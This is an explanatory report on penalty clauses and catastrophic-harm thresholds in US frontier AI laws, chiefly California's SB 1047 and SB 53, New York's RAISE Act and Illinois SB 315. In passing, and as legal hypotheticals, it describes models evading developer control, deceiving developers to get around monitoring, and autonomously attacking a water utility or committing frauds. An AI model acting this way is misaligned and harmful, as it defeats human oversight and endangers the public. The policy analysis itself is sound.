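# Catastrophic-harm thresholds and fines in frontier AI law

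## How a penalty clause in an AI safety law is built

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models and set fines for violations. Three US states have enacted such laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois was the third state, with SB 315. Dougherty (2026) reported on July 6, 2026, in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that Governor JB Pritzker had signed it.

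All three laws set the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold defines the risk that a developer must plan for and report on. All three laws also allow a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which can be a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a broken promise about safety procedure. A developer can therefore owe the fine even if nobody was hurt, and a catastrophe does not trigger it unless the developer also committed one of these violations.

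*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as copies of one template, so a single set of definitions covers them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The state prescribes ten topics for the framework but leaves the content to the developer, which must then follow what it wrote.

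### The parts of the clause

Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is a useful example because it has all the usual parts of a penalty clause. It authorizes a civil penalty, which is money a court orders a violator to pay to the state without a criminal conviction.

Only large frontier developers can be fined under Section 25, although smaller frontier developers also have duties. They must publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that ignored all of these duties would face no such fine. The California and New York clauses have the same gap.

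Next come the penalty triggers, the acts or omissions that make a fine possible. Illinois has five:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework;
- failing to hire an independent auditor each year;
- failing to report a critical safety incident, the acts' term for an event that the state must hear about;
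- failing to comply with the developer's own frontier AI framework.

California and New York have the same triggers, except for the audit. None of the triggers requires an injury. The duty to report incidents comes closest, since some reportable incidents involve deaths, but the penalty there is for failing to report. A developer can defend a false statement by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that doing so was reasonable. The clause contains no other test of intent or negligence.

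These triggers result from a political choice. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more ambitious California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". Penalties under a law that mainly requires transparency will mostly be for failures of transparency.

Illinois caps the penalty a court may impose at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. New York has the same two caps, while SB 53 has a single cap of $1 million per violation. Below the cap, the amount depends on "the severity of the violation", and the drafters gave no list of factors or formula. A judge might well treat concealing an incident that killed 60 people as more severe than publishing a web page late, and set the fine near the cap, but the deaths could not raise it above the cap.

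None of the three laws defines how to count repeat violations. They don't specify whether the state must win a judgment on the first violation before the next one is "subsequent", or whether a report that arrives ten days late is one violation or ten. If an Illinois developer fails to publish five documents, the maximum penalty is $13 million if a court counts each one separately (one at $1 million and four at $3 million), but $1 million if it treats the lapse as a single violation.

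Last, all three states give the job of bringing the case to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. New York and Illinois also specify that their acts create no private right of action, so an injured person, a rival company or an advocacy group can't sue a developer for breaking these acts.

The legislatures gave no reason for this in the laws, but the rest of the design suggests some. Most of the triggers are failures toward the public at large. When a developer publishes its framework late, for example, no particular person loses anything that a court could repay. Secrecy is probably another reason. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and SB 53 includes a finding that disclosing such reports could threaten public safety (full text in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Private lawsuits would undermine that secrecy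 because each side can demand the other's documents. A single enforcer also spares developers from having many plaintiffs test the meaning of "severity" or "compliant document" in many courts at once.

The drawback is that enforcement depends on the budget and politics of one office, the attorney general's. If the attorney general doesn't sue, nobody else can collect the penalty. California made one exception, for whistleblowers. Under the text in AGORA, safety staff can sue an employer that retaliates against them, and a judge may award them attorney's fees if they win.

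### Five jobs for a harm threshold

The 50-death figure is a harm threshold, the number of casualties or dollars of damage at which a law treats a harm as catastrophic. Lawmakers have used such thresholds, or considered using them, for different purposes, which an invented case helps to distinguish. Suppose that a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million on computing to train a frontier model. While working unsupervised on a long task, the model breaks into the control system of a water utility. The contaminated water kills 60 people and injures no one else.

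In the enacted state laws, the threshold mainly defines the risk that developers must manage. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm above the threshold in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Damage to intangible property counts toward the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The definition covers an unsupervised attack on a water utility, so the developer's framework should have addressed that risk in advance.

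Suppose sixty people die from drinking the water, but the developer's framework met the law's requirements and the developer followed it, reported the deaths on time and made no misleading statements. The attorney general would have no grounds to sue under the penalty clause. If the developer had instead skipped tests it had committed to in its framework, it would face a fine even if engineers at the utility had cut the connection before anyone drank the water.

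The same number also helps to define a reportable incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, so 60 deaths would qualify but 40 probably would not. A single injury can also be reportable, because the laws separately cover any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. An incident can be reportable even without an injury if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

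A legislature could instead let harm trigger or enlarge a fine, as many readers assume the state laws do. SB 1047 came closest. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the main penalty applied only to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. That condition was far lower than the bill's threshold for "critical harm", which required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage for most of its categories. One death from the tainted water would have been enough if a violation of the bill caused it, and 60 deaths would not have raised the cap. Summaries tend to omit even this condition. The law firm Pillsbury's list of takeaways from the bill gave the size of the fines for "violations" without mentioning harm. For casualties to enlarge a fine, a law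 would need something like a cap that triples above 50 deaths, and none of the three enacted laws has such a step.

Thresholds can also favor the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a separate bill, would limit liability for "critical harms", which start at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report. The result is odd in the water case, because the families could sue as usual over 60 deaths, but at 100 deaths the bill would protect a developer that met these conditions. The bill has not become law. Its status page, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on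 May 22, 2026.

The remaining job is to let the government halt a model. Suppose that, earlier in the example, internal tests show the model can take over water-treatment controls, and the developer plans to release it anyway. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Since nobody would have died yet and the bill didn't define "mass casualties", a judge would have had to decide both how likely the attack was and whether the probable number of deaths was large enough. The three enacted laws have no comparable ban. New York and Illinois do forbid a large frontier developer to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but that is a registration rule that doesn't depend on how dangerous the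 model is.

### Four ways to size a fine

The states' main penalties are fixed sums. SB 1047 instead set penalties of up to 10 percent of training cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Under *Article 101* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may fine a general-purpose model provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York and Illinois also fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or leaves false information in it uncorrected. The state agency in charge imposes this daily penalty itself, after notice and a hearing.

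Applied to the invented developer, these methods give very different ceilings.

| Basis of the fine | Where it appears | Most the invented developer could owe for a first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | California, New York, Illinois | $1 million |
| Share of training cost | SB 1047 (vetoed) | $20 million, and only with harm or an imminent threat |
| Share of turnover | EU AI Act | $60 million |
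| Sum per day | New York, Illinois (disclosure filings) | $30,000 for a 30-day delay |

A fixed sum is the simplest penalty to apply because nobody has to value anything. It also stays the same as the company grows. For this developer, $1 million is a little over four hours of revenue. If its revenue were ten times higher, the same sum would be less than half an hour of revenue.

Basing the fine on training cost ties it to the scale of the model. SB 1047 valued the computing at average cloud market prices at the time of training, so a developer with its own cheap data centers could not have argued for a lower figure. The weakness is that a model can be cheap to train yet earn a lot of money or do a lot of damage. Falling computing prices would also lower the cap for an equally capable model trained later.

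A fine based on turnover is calculated from all of a company's sales, including those unrelated to AI. That makes the fine hard to ignore, though some would call it arbitrary when AI is a small part of the business.

A daily penalty grows with delay, so it gives a developer a reason to fix the problem sooner. It suits duties with a clear start and end, like a filing. But at $1,000 a day, a full year of not filing costs $365,000, well under the cap for one ordinary first violation. All of these figures are maximums, and a developer deciding how much care to take would discount them for the chance that the state never collects.

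### Penalties and damages

The families in the water case would receive nothing from a civil penalty. In Illinois the money goes into a fund connected with the attorney general's office, and SB 1047 would have sent its penalties to a state law-enforcement fund. Victims can seek damages, which are money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay the people it harmed, in an amount that reflects their loss. If a court put the loss at $5 million per death (an invented figure), the developer would owe the families $300 million, and the caps in the state laws would not limit that amount.

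The bar on private suits stops a family from suing over a breach of the AI law itself, but the family could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, because all three states' acts say that existing rights and remedies continue. The family would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the death, and the developer could answer that the utility or the model's user was to blame. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly preserves that defense.

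According to the text of SB 1047 in AGORA, the attorney general could have sought a civil penalty and, separately, monetary and punitive damages in the same lawsuit. Punitive damages are an extra sum that a court adds to punish especially bad conduct. Only the civil penalty had a cap based on training cost.

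## California's SB 1047: fines as a share of training cost, tied to harm

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses of the California legislature passed it at the end of August. The penalty clause is Section 22606 of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), here in its enrolled text, the version that went to the governor. Its caps of 10 percent of training cost for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one, which applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat, would have allowed fines of these sizes:

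| Computing cost of training | Cap for a first violation | Cap for each subsequent violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

The $100 million row is close to the smallest possible case for a newly trained model, because the bill covered such a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill set no limit on a developer's total fines. The maximum for four violations would have been 100 percent of the training cost, or $1 billion for the larger model.

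The bill would have made the fine harder to avoid. Courts would have had to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would hinder collection. Developers also couldn't have used their terms of service to shift liability onto their customers.

Some smaller penalties didn't depend on harm. Operators of large computing clusters and auditors who broke the bill's rules faced fixed caps of $50,000 and $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. A developer that retaliated against a whistleblower could owe a separate penalty under California's Labor Code. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a briefing by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, omits this last penalty when it says developers would face no civil penalties without harm or an imminent threat.

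### Critical harm and the lower bar for a fine

The bill's definition of "critical harm" covered four kinds of harm that a model caused or materially enabled:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for, with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
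- harmful conduct by a model under limited human oversight, with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The drafters set no number for "mass casualties" but provided for the $500 million figure to rise with inflation from 2026. The weapons category had no dollar figure, so a chemical attack that closed a port and cost $2 billion but hurt few people would have counted only under the final catch-all category. The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

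The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to test for the risk of it before release. Some harm to a person or to property was enough for a fine, even if it was not critical harm.

A developer might promise in its safety protocol to test whether its model can break into payment systems, then skip the test. The model might then steal money, and the attorney general might prove that skipping the test caused the theft. If the model cost $100 million to train, the fine would be capped at $10 million whether it stole $5,000 from one bank account or $5 billion.

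Proving the cause would be the hard part of that case. A skipped test might lead to an injury, but a late filing almost never does, so the harm condition would probably have ruled out fines for most paperwork violations. The later state laws mainly punish such violations.

Press coverage sometimes overstated the harm required before the state could sue. According to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, the attorney general could ask a company to stop a dangerous operation but could sue only after a "catastrophic event". The enrolled text did not require a catastrophe for a fine, and it allowed a lawsuit seeking a court order before any harm had occurred.

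### What changed in August 2024

The August amendments moved the harm condition from court orders to fines. In the July 3 version of the bill, six weeks earlier, the same 10 and 30 percent caps applied to any violation from 2026 onward, whether or not it caused harm. A judge could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

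| | Text of July 3, 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Main fine on a developer | Any violation | Only with harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Only with harm or an imminent threat; shutdown and deletion named as options | No harm condition in the bill; shutdown and deletion no longer named |
| Main state body | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency |
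| Yearly compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no new criminal liability |
| Duty of the developer | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |

The sponsors presented the change to the fines as a concession. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he wrote that the change answered concerns about "premature enforcement". He also played down the looser wording on court orders. Existing California law allows an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so he thought the bar remained high but "reachable when truly necessary".

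The attorney general would therefore have kept several powers that didn't depend on harm. The office would have received yearly compliance statements and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. It could also have demanded unredacted safety protocols and audit reports. If these documents showed a serious problem, it could have asked a judge to intervene. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of making the developer fix a vulnerability before continuing to sell the model. If a threat was imminent, the office could also have sought a fine before any injury occurred.

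Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked for many of these changes. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) opposed "pre-harm enforcement", meaning state lawsuits over the quality of a developer's precautions before anything had gone wrong. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse, and that developers would then have to follow its mistakes.

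Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. If weaknesses in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist or another user had initiated the events. The company argued that developers should be treated this way, unlike laptop makers, because they can train a model to refuse destructive requests, while laptop makers have no realistic way to prevent such misuse.

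Anthropic thought that its plan should also appeal to people who doubt catastrophic risk, since they could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril". This seems like the weakest part of the argument, because the developers most confident that nothing will go wrong would take the least care, and much of the risk would fall on other people.

Anthropic's letter did leave room for enforcement before harm if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, if it made materially false statements about the protocol, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. On fines, the enrolled text favored developers more than Anthropic had asked. A developer that published no protocol, or lied about the one it had, could face a court order but not the main fine unless the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 later made these kinds of violation punishable by up to $1 million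 each.

The legislature gave Anthropic less than it wanted on court orders. In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It still worried that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce the entire bill before any harm occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach". It also worried about the mandatory yearly audits, because auditors would have to judge whether a developer was taking "reasonable care". If the state handled this badly, the audits could bring back the prescriptive supervision that the amendments had removed. The dispute was about when the state could act, and neither letter asked for a different percentage.

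OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed the bill, arguing that such policy belonged at the federal level (Fortune, 2024). Changing the penalty clause could not have met that objection. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported the bill but called it a "tough call".

Other critics thought the amendments had ruined the bill. A group that works on AI transparency argued in Tech Policy Press that industry pressure had led Wiener to "effectively erase" the bill's enforcement mechanisms. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and 'water down' California's AI regulation* quoted de Castro e Silva, who objected that the revised bill "addresses safety only after damage has occurred".

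Both claims go too far, because the bill allowed injunctions and fines for imminent threats. But the critics had a point about ordinary negligence. A developer could have skipped its safety tests for years without owing a fine, as long as no harm or imminent threat resulted. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, but only after finding out, and the developer would have risked little more than an order to start testing.

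### Training cost as the basis for a fine

The bill's legislative findings don't explain why fines were based on training cost, but the rest of the text suggests some reasons. A developer would already have had to estimate this cost to learn whether the bill covered its model, so a court would have had a figure to start from. The developer could also have calculated its maximum fine for a first violation before releasing the model. Fines would have risen with the industry's spending on training, whereas the $1 million cap in SB 53 equals 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million run but 0.1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion run.

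Two companies that trained identical models would also have faced the same cap, even if one had large sales of phones or advertising. A turnover-based fine would count those sales.

The accounting would have been less simple than it looks. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* notes that legislators had to clarify the 10 percent penalty as early as June. The enrolled text settled one big question by counting only computing power, which leaves out salaries and data. Several questions remained open:

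- **Which training counts?** Developers often train a model further after the initial run. If the initial run cost $200 million and later rounds cost another $200 million, the cap for a first violation would be $20 million or $40 million, depending on whether a court included the later rounds.
- **What about a model built on another model?** The bill also covered a company that spent more than $10 million, and enough computing power, on fine-tuning (further training) of someone else's covered model. If the original model cost $100 million and the fine-tuning $12 million, the cap could be $1.2 million or $11.2 million.
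- **Which day's prices?** The coverage test used cloud prices at the start of training and accepted the developer's reasonable estimate. The penalty clause referred to prices "at the time of training" and didn't specify whose estimate to use. For a run that lasted many months, the two figures could differ.

A court could resolve these disputes with expert witnesses, as courts do in other valuation cases. The deeper problem is that cheap models can also be dangerous. A specialized model for designing viruses might cost $20 million to train and be more dangerous than a general chatbot that cost $1 billion, but its developer would have faced no fine under SB 1047 because the model fell below the $100 million threshold.

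The formula might also have discouraged some safety work. If a developer spent an extra $50 million on computing power to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training counted toward the total, the cap on the fine for a first violation would rise by $5 million. This disincentive is probably weak, since better safety training should also make a violation that causes harm less likely.

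### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the choice of models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system handled sensitive data or critical decisions, and for applying strict standards to even "the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

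Newsom didn't list the penalties among his reasons for the veto. His message doesn't mention the 10 and 30 percent caps, the harm condition or the attorney general's power to seek injunctions. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable," which sounds favorable to enforcement, and he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He may have objected to the penalty clause without saying so, but nothing in the message suggests that he vetoed the bill because its fines were too high.

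Newsom's main objection counts indirectly against the fine. If cost is a bad guide to which models are dangerous, it is also a bad guide to how large a fine should be, though he didn't draw that conclusion himself.

Newsom was right that the bill would have missed small models, and the state could not have fixed this by regulation. Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum training cost could only have been adjusted for inflation. The obvious remedy would have been to cover more models, but the bill's industry opponents were not asking for that. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the cost test, but its revenue test still exempts a small company with a cheap, dangerous model from the fines.

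## California's SB 53: a single cap of $1 million per violation

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. In between, a group of experts he had convened published a report on frontier AI, and Wiener, who sponsored both bills, used some of its recommendations in the new one. Under Section 22757.15 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a court may fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, and the cap does not rise for repeat violations.

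### Four failures that can lead to a fine

The first item on the clause's list is failing to publish or transmit a compliant document. Several documents count:

- The frontier AI framework has to be on the developer's website. If the developer changes it materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.
- Each new or substantially modified model needs a transparency report by the day of its release. Parts of this are trivial, such as the languages the model supports, but a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
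- The state's Office of Emergency Services must receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

A developer can also owe a fine for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it follows its framework.

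Failing to report a critical safety incident is another violation. Developers usually have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, but if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer can then choose to meet California's reporting requirement by following the federal rule.

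The last failure, not following the framework, depends on what the developer promised in it. If a developer commits to outside testing before every release, skipping the test once is a violation. A developer that promises only to "consider" outside testing could skip it with much less legal risk. This gives developers some reason to write vague frameworks, although one too vague to cover the ten required topics might not be "compliant".

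SB 53's fine of up to $1 million doesn't apply to every duty in the law. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, but failing to do so doesn't trigger the fine unless the developer committed to the review in the framework itself. Retaliation against whistleblowers falls under a separate part of the law. SB 53 provides for court orders to stop a violation only for employees facing retaliation, so an attorney general who wanted to block a release after a skipped test would have to rely on some other law.

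Repeating a violation can lead to a larger fine, but only up to the cap of $1 million per violation. A judge who imposed $200,000 for one skipped test might decide that the fourth was more severe and impose $900,000, but the fine for the fifth could not exceed $1 million. The law does not limit the total, so five separate violations could cost $5 million.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

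New York and Illinois later copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", which excludes conceivable but remote scenarios. It can arise from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, so a model that never leaves the company's own servers counts. The model would have to "materially contribute" to the harm, but it wouldn't have to be the only cause.

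The harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would probably be enough. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold. SB 53 does not define "serious injury" and, unlike SB 1047, does not adjust the dollar figure for inflation.

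All of this harm has to come from a single incident. Suppose a model acting on its own commits 2,000 frauds against unrelated victims and steals $1 million each time. The losses total $2 billion, but a court might well treat them as 2,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or listed crime carried out without human supervision, or evading human control. The supervision condition excludes many incidents, such as an attack on a power grid, regardless of the death toll, in which a human hacker directs the model step by step.

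Besides falls in share value, the law excludes three kinds of risk:

- Information doesn't count if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A recipe in a chemistry textbook would qualify for this exclusion, but one available only from rival chatbots would not.
- Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count, which would cover a lawful military operation.
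- Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model made no material contribution. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions use the same harm thresholds but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model". The law therefore also protects a safety employee at a frontier developer who raises concerns about one of the company's smaller models.

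### From 100 casualties to 50

The bill's text of July 8, 2025 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Wiener agreed to lower it to 50 in a package of amendments for a hearing on July 16. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included the package in their analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They explained many of the amendments at length but gave no reason for this one.

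Halving the death threshold formally brought more scenarios into the definition, but a developer assessing a risk in advance can rarely tell an attack that would kill 60 people from one that would kill 110. The threshold probably matters more after an event, when the developer has to decide whether the harm was large enough to report.

Other changes between July and September narrowed the law, and some of them look more important than the casualty figure.

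| | Text of July 8, 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by a model | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
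| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |

The July wording could have treated the 2,000 frauds as one course of conduct, and it would also have covered the human hacker's attack on the power grid. The rule on model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, also changed. If a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would now have to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if somebody was hurt.

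Summaries of the law leave out most of this. Even the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the Senate's final vote, reduces catastrophic risks to events causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", omitting serious injuries and the conditions on the model's behavior.

### The tiers that Wiener dropped

The July 8 text left the size of the fines blank, including a separate maximum for willful or reckless violations. The July amendments added a scale based on whether the developer violated the law knowingly and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

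| Violation | Cap under the July tiers | Cap in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no such risk | $10,000, and nothing if the developer fixed a first violation within 30 days of notice | $1 million |
| Knowing, no such risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with such a risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

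The secondary accounts of a $10 million tier are therefore correct, but the tier was narrow. Only a developer that committed more than one knowing and dangerous violation could have owed that much. None of the tiers required an injury, and a developer could have owed the smaller fines without creating a material risk. A material risk of one death was enough to move a violation to a higher tier, so the 50-person threshold was not a minimum.

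The September 5 text no longer had the tiers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote a second analysis for a September 11 hearing, which listed the cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million among changes made "to address opposition concerns". It also listed the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The staff didn't say which opponents had asked for the lower fine. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 8 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

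This change lowered the maximum fine only for developers that repeatedly and knowingly created danger. The maximum stayed the same for a first violation of that kind and rose by a factor of 10 or 100 for less serious violations. For a report published late by mistake, the cap rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and the developer no longer had a chance to fix the problem.

The single cap also makes the attorney general's job easier. To get more than $10,000 under the tiers, the state would have had to prove either that the developer knew about the violation or that the violation created a material risk. Much of the evidence would have been inside the company. The state can now seek any amount up to $1 million by proving the violation and then arguing about its severity. But two other changes helped developers. The July amendments would have allowed a fine for any violation of the transparency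 rules, while the final law allows fines only for four listed violations. Legislators also added the exception for honest and reasonable statements in September.

A judge could still approximate the old scale by imposing $10,000 for a late web page and $1 million for a knowing, dangerous breach of a framework. But judges can no longer impose ten times that amount when a developer repeats the dangerous breach.

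### A lie with no victims and a disaster with no violation

Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model can guide a person with little training through making a nerve agent. The developer releases the model anyway and claims in its transparency report that the tests found no meaningful help with chemical weapons. Nobody asks the model about nerve agents, and six months later the company withdraws it for commercial reasons.

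The developer has still made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The rule exists because other people rely on such reports. For example, a government agency deciding which models to examine first might have given this one lower priority.

The exception for false statements applies only if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It would probably apply if careful testers had missed the danger. If the company sincerely believed its model was safe but had run only a handful of tests, a court could find the statement honest but unreasonable, and the exception would not apply.

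Suppose terrorists question another developer's model in a way its testers hadn't thought of, and use its answers to kill 200 people. As in the water-utility case, the developer owes no fine if it published its documents, told the truth, followed its framework and reported the incident on time.

The legislature seems to have understood this limit. Its introductory findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to foreseeable risks. But it didn't create a duty of care enforced by a fine. SB 1047 had contained such a duty.

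A disaster could still lead to a fine indirectly, by prompting an investigation that might not otherwise have happened. Investigators looking into the 200 deaths might find that the company had skipped a promised test or played down a warning in its report.

A developer can also lower its own standards. If it no longer wants to run an expensive test, it can remove the test from its framework, then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the justification to be good. Outsiders can criticize the change, but once the test is out of the framework, skipping it isn't a violation.

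### Finding and proving violations

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with a model release, which OpenAI disputed. The group cannot sue under SB 53, but it can publish its evidence and hope that the attorney general acts.

Disputes of this kind are likely to depend on what a framework promises. Under the July version of the bill, an independent auditor would have reported each year from 2030 on whether the developer had substantially followed its protocol (the earlier name for the framework). The auditor would also have had to point out any passage too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. Under the final law, the attorney general has to assess compliance without an auditor's report.

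Evidence of a violation may be hard to get because developers can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't expressly give the attorney general a right to demand those versions, so the office would presumably rely on its general investigative powers.

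Employees are another source of evidence, but SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The September amendments also removed contractors from the bill's protection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, outside testers who try to break a model's safeguards are therefore unprotected by the bill, although they may be among the first to notice that a published claim is false.

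Money is a further constraint. The California Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, estimated that its work under the bill would cost $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, according to the Senate Rules Committee. The money would pay for eight staff and outside consultants, and the department said it couldn't do the work without new funding. The estimate is probably too high for the final law, because it included handling incident reports, which the legislature assigned to the Office of Emergency Services. Two maximum fines a year would only just cover the estimated $2 million, and SB 53 doesn't direct the fines to the attorney general's office.

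The public will see little of the reporting system. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregate information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. A reader might learn that developers reported four incidents without learning which developers.

The $1 million cap has not changed since SB 53 was signed. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) reproduces the penalty clause in its original wording.

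### Arguments over the size of the cap

Three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" in a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September. They wanted the state to focus on material failures and to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before fining them.

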